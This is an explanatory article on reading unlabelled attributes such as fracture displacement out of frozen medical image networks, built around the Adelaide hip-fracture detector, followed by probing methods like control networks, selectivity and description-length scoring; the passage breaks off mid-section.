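# Reading unlabelled attributes out of medical image networks, and what this shows about black-box models

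## What is the claim, and what does a reader need to know to judge it?

An image network is a computer model that turns the pixels of a picture into an answer about it. In medicine the answer is usually narrow, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Developers collect thousands of pictures with the right answers attached, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its answers match. People call these models black boxes because the steps from pixels to answer come out of this adjustment and no person chose them. One way to look inside is to take the numbers a trained network computes between the pixels and the answer, and train a second, much smaller model to predict an attribute from them. An attribute here is a property of the picture that nobody trained the network to predict, and the second model's prediction is called a readout.

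The best-known medical example comes from Adelaide. In 2018 a group there took a network that detected hip fractures and, without changing it, trained a second model to turn its inner numbers into a short description, such as "There is a mildly displaced comminuted fracture of the left neck of the femur." The words "displaced" and "comminuted" describe how the bone has broken, and the detector's training labels covered neither. The radiologist Lauren Oakden-Rayner, writing as Luke, discussed the work that year in a blog post, *Explain yourself, machine. Producing simple text descriptions for AI interpretability*. She stressed that the team had never retrained the image model, and concluded that it had already learned to identify such characteristics. She wrote, "Yes, it is a black box, but what is in there is pretty sensible," and called the finding "somewhat reassuring" for the next time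 people panicked about AI.

In the paper behind the post, *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence*, Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2018) only "hypothesise" that the network picked up the relevant features while learning to detect fractures. Oakden-Rayner presents this as a finding in the post, but adds that the work was one set of experiments on one dataset.

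### One broken hip

An invented patient, a woman of 82, has fallen in her kitchen and broken the neck of her femur, or thigh bone. The neck is the short bridge of bone between the shaft and the head, the ball that sits in the socket of the pelvis. Her X-ray, taken from the front, shows this top part of the femur. Her age and her fall are typical of this fracture. *Femoral neck fractures in adults with emphasis on surgical treatment* (Rogmark, Viberg and colleagues, 2025) gives a mean age of around 80 and lists a fall from standing height, often at home, as the most common cause.

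An emergency doctor can call a surgeon knowing only that a bone is fractured. The surgeon needs to know more, and three properties of the break matter most here. Together they make up fracture character.

Displacement is how far the broken parts have moved out of position. The vessels that supply the head of the thigh bone run along its neck, so a break there can interrupt the blood supply, and the break may fail to heal or the head may die. If the parts have hardly moved, surgeons usually fix them in place with screws or pins. If they have moved, Rogmark and colleagues recommend replacing the head with an artificial one in most older patients. Younger and more active people usually keep their own bone even when the parts have moved, though about a third of them need another operation within five years. For the 82-year-old woman, displacement may well decide which operation she has.

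Comminution means that the bone has broken into several fragments, which carry load badly. For breaks lower down, where the neck meets the shaft, *Lateral Femoral Neck and Peritrochanteric Fractures* (Capece, Giudice and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard sliding screw and plate fails more often when the bone is comminuted. In unstable fractures of this kind, roughly 5–8% of patients need reoperation after receiving a nail inside the shaft, compared with 10–15% after a sliding screw and plate. *Evaluation of Risk Factors for Revision Surgery After Proximal Femoral Nailing* found that, among patients treated with a nail, fragmentation of the inner rear wall of the bone was significantly more frequent in those who needed a second operation.

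Impaction means that the break has driven one part of the bone into another. It can be hard to see because there may be no gap. Treatment depends partly on which way the head has tipped. If the angle between neck and shaft has opened (valgus), surgeons have traditionally treated the fracture as stable. If the angle has closed (varus) and the break is just below the head, the guidance summarised by the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons (AAOS, 2024) is to replace the joint. The stability of valgus-impacted breaks is disputed. *The significance of reduction of valgus-intercalated femoral neck fracture* reports that CT scans of these breaks show substantial movement of the head, and that surgeons have not agreed on the best treatment.

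Experts also disagree about what they see. The common Garden scale sorts fractures of the femoral neck into four grades, but readers apply it so inconsistently that, as Rogmark and colleagues note, surgeons often merge the four into two, "undisplaced" and "displaced". Capece and colleagues report agreement between observers of about 0.30 to 0.60 on the kappa scale for the systems used to classify fractures near the shaft, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gale and colleagues, however, called it "trivial" to describe a fracture that one already knows is there. Both views may be right, because Gale and colleagues used simpler descriptive terms than the surgical scales do. But researchers can only score a readout of displacement against a person's judgement of it, which is itself partly noise.

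### From pixels to a score

The woman's X-ray enters the network as a grid of brightness values. Each unit in the first layer takes a patch of pixels, multiplies every value by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. One unit may respond to bright edges that slope to the left, another to a certain grain in the bone. Each later layer does the same to the outputs of the layer before it, and the Adelaide detector has 172 layers. Units in later layers draw on larger areas of the image and can respond to more complicated patterns.

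The numbers that come out of an inner layer are the features. In what follows they will mostly be those of the last layer before the output. The final layer does something quite plain with them. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds everything up and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_D f_D + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

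Here the $f$'s are features, the $w$'s their weights, and $b$ is a constant. A toy network with three features shows how much can go on behind one score. Suppose $f_1$ responds to a thin crack, $f_2$ to a step in the outline of the bone and $f_3$ to a tilt of the head, with weights 4, 4 and 0 and a constant of −2. (The numbers are made up, and real features seldom have such tidy meanings.)

| Hip | Crack, $f_1$ | Step, $f_2$ | Tilt, $f_3$ | Score |
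|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisplaced fracture | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.88 |
| Displaced fracture (the woman of 82) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| No fracture | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.23 |

The two fractures get the same output score, but anyone who sees the features can tell them apart at once.

Training sets all the weights, which typically start as random numbers. The training algorithm feeds an X-ray into the network, compares the resulting score with the label people gave the image, and slightly adjusts every weight in every layer in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this with more images, many thousands of times. The label "fracture" covers both the woman's displaced break and a hairline crack, so training does not reward the network for telling them apart.

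The Adelaide labels were slightly more detailed than that. Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2017), who introduced the detector in *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks*, also trained it to classify breaks as inside or outside the joint capsule. Oakden-Rayner's post lists fine-grained location among the things the network learned without being trained on them, but this is only partly true. Fracture character is a clearer example because the detector had no labels for it.

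### Freezing, probing and AUC

Once training is over, the developers can freeze the network, meaning they stop changing its weights, so the same X-ray always yields the same features. Someone then labels each fracture "displaced" or "undisplaced" and trains a small model, the probe, to predict these new labels from the features alone. In the toy network the probe could be as simple as $f_2 - f_1$, which gives +0.8 for the woman and −0.8 for the undisplaced fracture. The Adelaide probe was more elaborate, since it wrote sentences, but it also worked from the frozen detector's features. If a probe can predict an attribute from the features, the features encode it.

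Researchers often measure a detector or a probe by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that it gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. If a detector gives two broken hips 0.9 and 0.6, and three sound ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the broken hip scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one broken and one sound hip, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving all five would leave the AUC unchanged. This suits these networks' scores, which Oakden-Rayner compared to an ordered list. A score of 0.88 does not mean that the woman has an 88% chance of a fracture, unless someone has separately checked and adjusted the scores to work as probabilities.

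### The questions inside the claim

"What is in there is pretty sensible" is a short sentence with several claims packed into it, and they can come apart.

The first question is whether the network encodes the attribute, in this case displacement. We can test this directly by checking whether a probe predicts displacement better than guessing on X-rays it wasn't trained on.

Oakden-Rayner wrote that the model had "already learned" fracture characteristics, which implies that diagnostic training put them there. Nobody retrained the network, which supports part of this claim by ruling out that the detector's weights changed to suit the new labels. But a displaced hip looks different from an undisplaced one, and almost any system that converts images into numbers will produce somewhat different numbers for the two. A probe might be able to read displacement from a network with random weights,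 or from one trained only on photographs of dogs and furniture. To tell whether diagnostic training was responsible, one has to probe such a control network as well and compare the results.

A network can encode an attribute without using it in the diagnosis. In the toy example, a probe could predict displacement from $f_3$ alone, which is 0.8 for the woman and 0.2 for the undisplaced fracture. Yet $f_3$ has a weight of zero in the final layer, so changing it would leave the score at 0.88. A probe alone therefore can't show whether the network uses an attribute. To find out, a researcher has to change the attribute inside the network and see whether the diagnosis changes.

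The last question is whether reading out an attribute explains the network's decision. Suppose displacement passes all the earlier tests, and the probe prints "moderately displaced fracture" under the woman's X-ray. Even if that correctly describes her hip, it faithfully explains her score only if the score depended on the displacement, and it could have depended on something else in the image. Gale and colleagues conceded that a doctor's own account "may not accurately reflect the decision making process". They replied that doctors accept such accounts from one another every day. That is a fair point about what doctors will accept, but it would not help a patient whose score came from a flaw in the image.

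### Two meanings of "black box"

Some automatic systems are easy to follow. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of an autopilot that runs on written rules, such as lifting the nose if it drops. Anyone can review a flight and see which rule caused each movement. The toy network above is nearly as easy to follow, since its three features have names and its weights fit on one line. By contrast, for each X-ray, the Adelaide detector passed on 412 unnamed numbers for each of 64 regions of the image.

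People who call such a network a black box may mean that nobody knows what its features stand for. That complaint is about the model as a whole, and one could answer it by working out which patterns the units respond to, without mentioning any patient. Or they may mean that nobody knows why a particular patient got a particular score. Knowing what every feature stands for would not answer that, because one would still have to find out which features made the difference for that patient. In her doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, Oakden-Rayner (2021) makes much the same distinction between "global" explainability, which concerns how a model makes decisions in general, and "local" explainability, which concerns a single case. In philosophy, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) divide the subject a little differently in *What is Interpretability?*,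 asking separately what it is to explain a network's output and what it is for a network to be interpretable.

Taken literally, the 2018 sentence is about the first meaning. "What is in there" refers to the features, and "pretty sensible" means that they track things a radiologist would recognise. The post, however, starts from the second meaning. It opens with the question of whether we can trust a decision when we don't understand the factors behind it, and it presents the generated sentences as a way for a model to explain its decisions. A doctor who found such a sentence under the woman's X-ray would naturally read it as the reason for her score.

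## What did the hip-fracture experiment do, and what did it find?

To build the detector, Gale and colleagues took all the pelvic X-rays made at the Royal Adelaide Hospital between 2005 and 2015 and searched surgical records and radiology reports for fractures. The resulting labels were about 95% accurate. They trained a network on these labels, and Oakden-Rayner, the team's radiologist, rechecked the images in which the network found a fracture but which were labelled as having none. After several rounds of this and one check of the fractures the network had missed, she had reviewed only 3,371 cases by hand, and the labels on the test images were more than 99.9% accurate.

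The detector is a DenseNet, a design in which a layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers, not only the one just before it. Many medical networks start from weights already trained on everyday photographs, but this one started from random weights, so whatever is readable in its features didn't come from such photographs. The detector reached an AUC of 0.994 on the test images. With its threshold set to catch more fractures, it detected 95% of them, compared with a deliberately generous estimate of 97% for the hospital's radiologists.

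For the sentence experiment, Gale and colleagues count 50,363 images (probably single hips, since the earlier paper cut every pelvis image in two) and 4,010 fractures. They used 41,032 images for training, 4,754 for choosing between versions of the model and 4,577 for the final test, with no patient in more than one group. The image counts add up to the stated total, but the fracture counts (2,923, 414 and 348) add up to only 3,685, and the team does not account for the other 325. The 2017 paper reports 53,278 images and a smaller test set, though it also has 348 test fractures. The mismatch probably matters little for the results, because the team scored the sentences only on fractures.

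### Why such simple sentences?

Gale and colleagues thought that machine-learning specialists want an interpretable model to show its mechanism, while doctors want the kind of explanation they already get from other doctors. For a narrow question, that explanation is short. Oakden-Rayner wrote that fewer than five key findings define most diseases a radiologist could name. For appendicitis, they are an enlarged appendix and streaky fat around it.

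Real reports describe those few findings inconsistently. Different radiologists will word the same fracture differently, as will one radiologist on different days, so a model trained on real reports has to learn phrasing habits as well as the state of the bone. The best report-writing systems of the time still produced repetitive text with bad grammar, and sometimes named the wrong side of the body. The Adelaide team had the original report sentences for their fractures but judged them too inconsistent for a model to learn from.

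Oakden-Rayner relabelled the fractures using seven descriptive labels, presumably four grades of displacement (subtle, mild, moderate and severe) plus comminution, impaction and avulsion (a torn-off fragment). She labelled all 4,010 fractures in under three hours, or less than 2.7 seconds each, whereas the original dataset had taken six months. A fixed template then turned the labels into sentences of the form "There is a … fracture of the … neck of femur", with slots for character and location. Every hip without a fracture got the same sentence, "No fracture was identified on this study". The sentences used a total vocabulary of 26 words.

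### How the probe wrote a sentence

With the detector frozen, the team took the output of its last layer of pattern-detecting units, an 8 by 8 map that holds 26,368 numbers per image. This map was the input to the probe, an LSTM ("long short-term memory"), which is a network that produces a sequence one step at a time and carries a set of numbers from each step to the next as memory. It had two layers with 512 memory values each.

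At every step the probe gives each of the 64 regions a weight between 0 and 1, and multiplies that region's features by it. This is called attention, and it lets the probe draw on the region around the break for one word and on another region for the next. The weighted features pass through the two layers. An output layer then combines the result with the previous word and gives a probability to each possible next word, including a marker that ends the sentence. In training, the algorithm adjusts the probe to make this loss small:

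$$\ell = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p_t$$

Here $L$ is the number of words in the correct sentence and $p_t$ is the probability the probe gave the correct word at position $t$. If it gives every correct word a probability of 1, the loss is zero. Most of the words are the same for every fracture, so the probe can learn them without using the X-ray. Only the few words in the slots depend on the features.

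The detector computes its score from the same map, but first averages each of the 412 features over the 64 regions. The probe therefore had access to information that the final diagnostic step discards, such as whether two strong responses were side by side or far apart.

### Scoring by matching words

The first results use BLEU, a score devised for machine translation. It counts how many short runs of words in a generated sentence also occur in the reference sentence:

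$$\text{BLEU} = B \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

In this formula $p_1$ is the share of single words that match, $p_2$ the share of two-word runs, and so on up to four-word runs. $B$ is a penalty for sentences that are too short and equals 1 when the lengths agree. People usually multiply the result by 100.

On the 348 test fractures, the probe scored 77.97, while the same architecture trained on the original report sentences scored 25.67. This difference may be less meaningful than it looks, because a template sentence can be badly wrong and still match most of its reference. Suppose the reference for the 82-year-old woman reads "there is a severely displaced comminuted fracture of the subcapital neck of femur" (subcapital means just below the head). If the probe writes "mildly" instead of "severely", 12 of the 13 words still match, but the wrong word might be the one that matters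 most to her surgeon.

| Matching runs, % | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mildly" for "severely" | 92.3 | 83.3 | 72.7 | 60.0 | 76.1 |
| Same error, and "transcervical" for "subcapital" | 84.6 | 66.7 | 45.5 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Adelaide probe, template sentences | 91.9 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 67.7 | 77.97 |
| Adelaide probe, original reports | 65.0 | 37.9 | 24.2 | 15.9 | 25.67 |

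The first two rows are worked examples, and the last two are the experiment's results. A sentence with the wrong severity scores about as well as the probe did on average. A sentence that also gets the location wrong still scores far above the model trained on real reports.

Gale and colleagues do not report what a model would score if it ignored the X-ray and always wrote the same sentence. A rough estimate is possible because *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a later paper on the same detector, lists the labels of 643 fractures from the dataset. Of these, 36% were severely displaced, 30% moderately, 29% mildly, and 6% were subtle. About 26% were comminuted, and half were pertrochanteric, meaning lower down, where the neck meets the shaft. On fractures like these, writing "there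 is a severely displaced fracture of the pertrochanteric neck of femur" every time would earn a BLEU of about 65, because ten of its twelve words are rarely wrong. The estimate leaves out impaction and torn-off fragments, which would lower the score somewhat. If it is roughly right, the features added about 13 BLEU points, and most of the 52-point gap between the two versions of the probe comes from the template.

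The team called the high score unsurprising, and they left out the unbroken hips because the identical "no fracture" sentences would have inflated the score. Oakden-Rayner pointed out in her post that BLEU measures whether the words match, not whether the meaning does, so the team also checked the content.

### Scoring by eye

Oakden-Rayner compared the generated sentences for 200 randomly chosen test fractures with the images and judged whether each sentence described the fracture appropriately. She did the same for the sentences in the original radiology reports.

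| Appropriate description of | Generated sentences | Original reports |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture character | 98% | 78% |
| Location | 90% | 99% |

The probe scored higher than the hospital's radiologists on fracture character, mostly because the radiologists' reports left the character out. A radiologist who writes only "there is a transcervical fracture" has not misjudged the displacement, but the template had a slot for displacement in every fracture sentence. The comparison shows that the probe included these details more consistently, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the probe identified them more accurately.

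Most of the location errors were off by one place, such as labelling a subcapital fracture as transcervical, the next place down the neck. The detector's training labels only separated breaks inside the joint capsule from those outside it, and both of these locations are inside. Somewhat surprisingly, the probe still did worse on location, for which the detector had received some labels, than on character, for which it had received none. One possible reason is that Oakden-Rayner marked one more strictly than the other.

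The radiologist who labelled the fractures also graded the output, and the paper describes no second grader and no attempt to hide which sentences the model had written. If she tended to call a certain kind of break "moderate", the probe would have learned the habit from her labels, and she would then have marked its answer correct when another radiologist might not have. This is a real weakness because surgeons agree poorly on grades of hip fracture.

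The 98% is also hard to reconcile with the word-matching score. A fracture sentence has about a dozen words, so a single-word match of 91.9% means that an average of nearly one word per sentence differed from the reference. Wrong locations would account for about a tenth of a word per sentence. Fractures that the probe missed can't account for much either, since a sentence denying the fracture would have failed on character. Most of the remaining mismatches were presumably in the words for character, yet Oakden-Rayner accepted the character in 98% of the sentences she read. She may have accepted near misses, such as "moderately" where her label had been "severely". Or perhaps her labels, made in under three seconds each, were not what she would have written on a second look. In either case, the 98% measures how often a radiologist found the descriptions acceptable, not how often the probe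 recovered the exact grade.

How impressive the 98% figure is depends on how strictly the grader marked displacement. Under strict marking, no fixed sentence could have passed on more than 36% of the 643 listed fractures, the share with the most common grade of displacement. If the grader accepted an error of one grade either way, "moderately displaced" would have been acceptable for 94% of them. But a fixed sentence that didn't mention comminution would still have failed on the 26% that were comminuted, provided she treated the omission as she had in the reports, so it could have passed on at most 74%. The probe therefore did read something about fracture character from the features. The evidence is better for comminution than for displacement, and there is none for impaction alone, because the authors give no accuracy for each attribute.

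### What five doctors thought of the sentences

The team then showed five doctors, who were between three and seven years out of medical school, 30 of the test fractures (ten mildly displaced, ten moderately and ten severely). The doctors had to imagine that the diagnosis came from an unknown and untrusted source, and they scored three kinds of explanation from 1 (completely unsatisfactory) to 10 (perfect). The explanations were a heatmap, the generated sentence, and both together. A heatmap colours the parts of the image that most affected the network's score.

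| Explanation | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4.4 | 2–6 |
| Sentence | 7.0 | 6–8 |
| Both | 8.8 | 8–9 |

The ranges for heatmaps and sentences only just touch, so the preference probably doesn't come from one enthusiastic doctor. Five doctors is still a small group, though. The abstract of the paper's first version said that "doctors" preferred the sentences. The conference version, *Producing radiologist quality reports for interpretable deep learning* (Gale, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, 2019), more carefully says "the cohort of doctors tested". The rest of the abstract makes the same claims.

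The choice of cases matters more than the number of doctors. All 30 hips were broken, and none of the fractures was subtle. No doctor saw a convincing sentence under a healthy hip that the detector had wrongly called fractured, which is where an explanation would have had to prove useful. The team also didn't include sentences from another source, such as a radiologist who had never seen the detector's output, and those might well have scored 7.0 too. The ratings measure how much doctors liked the sentences, and a doctor can like a sentence without knowing whether it has anything to do with the detector's score.

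### Had the detector already learned fracture character?

Gale and colleagues supposed that their network had already learned features that could explain its decisions. In their discussion, they argue that any image network that matches human experts at a medical task "will already have learned to identify" such features. They expect this to hold for much of radiology, dermatology and pathology, where a few findings are enough to make most diagnoses.

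It is a reasonable guess. A step in the outline of the bone is good evidence of a fracture and also a sign of displacement, so a network that looks for steps will know something about both. The detector's mistakes also vary with displacement. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that it caught 90% of subtle fractures, compared with 98.1% of all fractures and every one of the moderately displaced ones. Its output therefore carries some trace of how far the bone has moved. That could be mere visibility, though, since a bigger break is easier to see, and a network can respond more strongly to obvious fractures without having anything like a feature for displacement. (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) later carried out a full audit of the detector.)

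The experiment could not test the hypothesis, because the team did not run the same probe on a control network, such as a DenseNet with random weights.

The probe's size makes this more pressing. Its second layer, an LSTM with 512 inputs and 512 memory values, had about 2.1 million weights (4 × 512 × 1,024), more than the 1,434,176 in the whole detector. The probe learned fracture character from 2,923 training fractures, so that layer alone had about 700 weights per fracture. The probe worked on test images it had not seen, so it can't just have memorised the answers. But a probe that large might itself be recognising displacement, from fairly raw information about edges and shapes.

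In a footnote to her post, Oakden-Rayner says that the team considered a much simpler design, with an ordinary classification layer on top of the detector and the sentences filled in afterwards. She expected it to perform the same, and describes their reason for preferring the LSTM (new words would be easier to add later) as "reasonably weak". The choice hardly matters for building a product, but the simpler design would have been a much better test of what the detector had learned, because a plain layer would have done less processing of its own and would have given a separate accuracy for displacement, comminution and impaction.

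### Training on the subtypes directly

One way to judge a readout is to compare it with a network trained on the finer labels from the start. Krogue, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Hip Fracture Identification and Functional Subclassification with Deep Learning*, built such a network with 3,034 hips from San Francisco (3,026 in the 2020 journal version, which has the same title). Two orthopaedic residents sorted the hips into six classes: no fracture, displaced fracture of the neck, nondisplaced fracture of the neck, fracture lower down between the bony prominences, and two kinds of earlier surgery. In doubtful cases they checked later scans, and where an operation had followed they took the label from the type of implant the surgeon had chosen.

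The network, a DenseNet first trained on photographs, classified 90.4% of the test hips correctly. It recognised 87.5% of the displaced neck fractures but only 46.2% of the nondisplaced ones. The test set had only 27 nondisplaced neck fractures, so the true rate for them could be anywhere from about 28% to 65%.

The Adelaide probe's 98% is hard to compare with these numbers because the San Francisco network had to find each fracture before classifying it, and it mostly failed at that first step. It labelled 42% of the nondisplaced fractures as no fracture and only 12% as displaced, and it labelled 7% of the displaced fractures as nondisplaced. So once the network had found a femoral neck fracture, it usually got the displacement right. This fits the Adelaide team's remark that a known fracture is easy to describe. It also suggests that getting a high score for describing obvious fractures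 is not difficult, whichever network the features come from.

Akbarian, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence model*, trained a newer network on 6,361 hip X-rays from a Swedish hospital, labelled using a detailed surgical classification. They report that its performance still varied by category, with AUCs from 0.76 to 0.99. The labels themselves also remain a problem. Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a deep learning-based automatic detection and classification model*, trained a network on Garden grades because, they say, conventional grading from X-rays or CT is often wrong, especially for the two lowest grades.

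### Has anyone repeated it?

Nobody seems to have repeated the Adelaide experiment on hips from another hospital, or added the missing control network. The closest successor is *ChexFract* (2025), which concerns fractures on chest X-rays. Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues used a language model to rewrite sentences from real reports into templates, and collected 18,710 pairs of images and descriptions. They then trained models to write such descriptions from the features of MAIRA-2's and CheXagent's image networks, which other groups had trained on chest X-rays in general. They froze the image network in some runs and let its weights change in others.

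They scored each model by whether its text correctly reported a fracture. These are the AUCs with the image network frozen:

| Frozen image network | Original sentences | Template sentences |
|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2, as released | 0.549 | 0.601 |
| MAIRA-2, after further training on fractures | 0.598 | 0.648 |
| CheXagent, as released | 0.511 | 0.546 |
| CheXagent, after further training on fractures | 0.654 | 0.681 |

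Templates helped in every row of the table, which supports the Adelaide team's case for simple sentences. When the image network was trained too, templates helped less consistently, and in one comparison the original sentences did clearly better. Freezing a competent medical network and training a text model on top does not guarantee a good readout. As released, the two networks gave readouts little better than guessing whether there was a fracture. Further training on fractures raised all the scores, as one would expect if such training puts fracture information into the features. But these AUCs are for the presence of a fracture, which the further training was meant to teach. Nechaev and colleagues also scored the descriptions for location, side, age of the fracture and metal implants. They did not score "displaced" or "comminuted", although their templates had room for both words.

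## How is an attribute read out of a frozen network and scored?

Researchers usually test a frozen network for an attribute with a probe, which is much simpler than the Adelaide team's sentence-writing LSTM. They choose a layer, run every X-ray through the network once and store that layer's features. Someone labels a subset of the fractures "displaced" (1) or "undisplaced" (0). The researchers then fit the probe to predict these labels from the stored features, using some of the labelled patients, and score it on the rest.

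The standard probe is linear, which means that it has the same form as the detector's own final layer:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of stored features, $w$ the list of their weights, and $w \cdot h$ the weighted sum. The result $p$ is the probability the probe gives to "displaced". In the toy network from earlier, weights of −4, 4 and 0 with $b = 0$ would give 0.96 for the woman of 82 and 0.04 for the undisplaced fracture. To fit the probe, a computer searches for the $w$ and $b$ that make this quantity as small as possible:

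$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The $y_i$ are the labels of the $N$ training fractures. The first part grows when the probe gives the right answer a low probability. The second part penalizes large weights, which discourages the probe from fitting quirks of a few cases. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) give a good current example of the detailed procedure in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*. They rescaled each feature using only the training images, tried four penalty strengths on subsets of the training group, refitted using the best strength on the whole group, and ran the result once on the test images.

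### Thermometers in a network

Alain and Bengio (2016) brought the linear probe to image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. In ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into categories, a probe on the raw pixels got 99% of the images wrong. The error fell almost steadily from block to block and reached 31% at the last one. These probes predicted the same categories that the network had learned from its labels. Alain and Bengio only suggest using other labels, in a short passage. Reading displacement out of a fracture detector puts that suggestion into practice.

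The falling error is surprising because a layer can't contain more information about the image than the layer before it. Alain and Bengio explain this with a photograph of a lion. A printout of the image file as rows of code holds at least as much information as the picture, but people can quickly recognise the lion only from the picture. Training similarly rearranges information into a form that a simple classifier can use. So a linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can read an attribute from the features, which is different from whether the features contain that information at all.

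### Layer, pooling and number of cases

The last layer isn't always the best place to probe. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes*, a 2026 paper on kidney scans, probed a network for abnormal kidneys at five depths. The AUC peaked at 0.605 at the fourth depth and dropped to 0.570 at the fifth. Many newer image networks are transformers. Each transformer layer consists of several operations, and a probe can be applied after any of them. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that choosing both the layer and the operation improved scores substantially more than choosing the layer alone.

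Pooling condenses the features of many image regions into one list. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) explains that networks like the Adelaide detector usually average over the regions, while transformers typically gather the whole image into a summary called the class token. Averaging weakens the signal from small findings. If a crack raises a feature by 1 in one of the detector's 64 regions, it raises the average by only 1/64, about 0.016.

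Nobody knows in advance which pooling scheme will work best. For CT scans, *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) tried five schemes with four training speeds each and chose the best combination using separate validation images. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark on retinal images, used one probe configuration for all networks and warns that other settings might change close comparisons. Either approach seems fine as long as it is applied equally to every network. If a researcher tries twenty probes on the diagnostic network and only one on the comparison network, part of the difference in scores will come from the larger search.

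The number of labelled cases matters because even a linear probe can memorise. With the Adelaide detector's 412 averaged features, it can fit any labels, including random ones, on up to 413 fractures (barring coincidences in the data). With the full map of 26,368 numbers, it could do the same for all 2,923 training fractures. The penalty on large weights limits memorisation, but the score on the training cases is still a poor measure of how well the probe reads the attribute.

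### When the probe does the work

Testing on new patients guards against memorised answers, but a strong probe can still work out the attribute for itself, as the Adelaide LSTM may have done. If a network passed the X-ray through unchanged, a large probe on top of it would be an ordinary displacement classifier, and its success would show only that displacement is visible in X-rays. Real features fall somewhere between the unchanged X-ray and a ready-made displacement signal, and the probe's accuracy alone doesn't show where. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) lists this problem and the need for more training data among the main concerns about larger probes.

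The most basic comparison is with the majority guess, the score for always giving the most common answer. If a finding is absent in 95% of patients, a probe can be 95% accurate by always answering "absent", without using the features.

A better comparison uses a control network that has had no diagnostic training. Its weights are random or come from training on everyday photographs. The researcher fits the same kind of probe to it, with the same images and labels. Any accuracy the probe reaches on the control network doesn't depend on diagnostic training, and it may be high. Alain and Bengio found that passing handwritten digits through layers with random weights cut a linear probe's error from 8% to 2%.

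One random network may be lucky or unlucky, so it is better to use several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating this as a significance test. If $k$ out of $B$ randomised networks score at least as well as the real one, then

$$\hat p = \frac{1+k}{1+B}$$

With 19 random networks, none of which matches the diagnostic network, $\hat p$ is 1/20, or 0.05. The paper adds that different kinds of randomisation test different things, so researchers should report which one they used. A test against random weights doesn't show whether training on photographs would have done as well as training on X-rays.

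### Control tasks and selectivity

One can also keep the network and change the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be tag 17. The features can't contain these made-up tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

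| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags, % | Random tags, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes score about the same on the real tags. But the large probe does nearly as well on the random tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence of what ELMo's features contain. Selectivity can also distinguish networks that have similar accuracy. A linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on an untrained control network, although its accuracies of 96.6% and 96.3% might suggest that training had added nothing.

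The control score doesn't measure only the probe, because features that identify the word make random tags easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74.48% on random tags even though other tests suggested that it contributed little itself.

X-rays contain nothing like a word that recurs with the same tag, but a researcher can still shuffle the displacement labels among the fractures. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did this ten times with geographical labels and averaged the results. But no probe can predict shuffled labels for new patients better than guessing, so on test images this version of selectivity is little more than the probe's margin over always guessing the most common label. Shuffled labels are more informative on the training images, where they show how much the probe can memorise. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues,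 2020) uses them this way to measure a probe's complexity.

### Counting the effort

Two probes may reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by imagining two people who both have the features, of whom only one has the labels. She sends him the labels in as few bits as possible. They send the first batch without any help, fit the same probe to it, use its predictions to compress the next batch, refit on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

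$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $t_i$ is the number of cases sent after batch $i$, $S$ is the number of batches, and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe fitted to the first $t_i$ cases.

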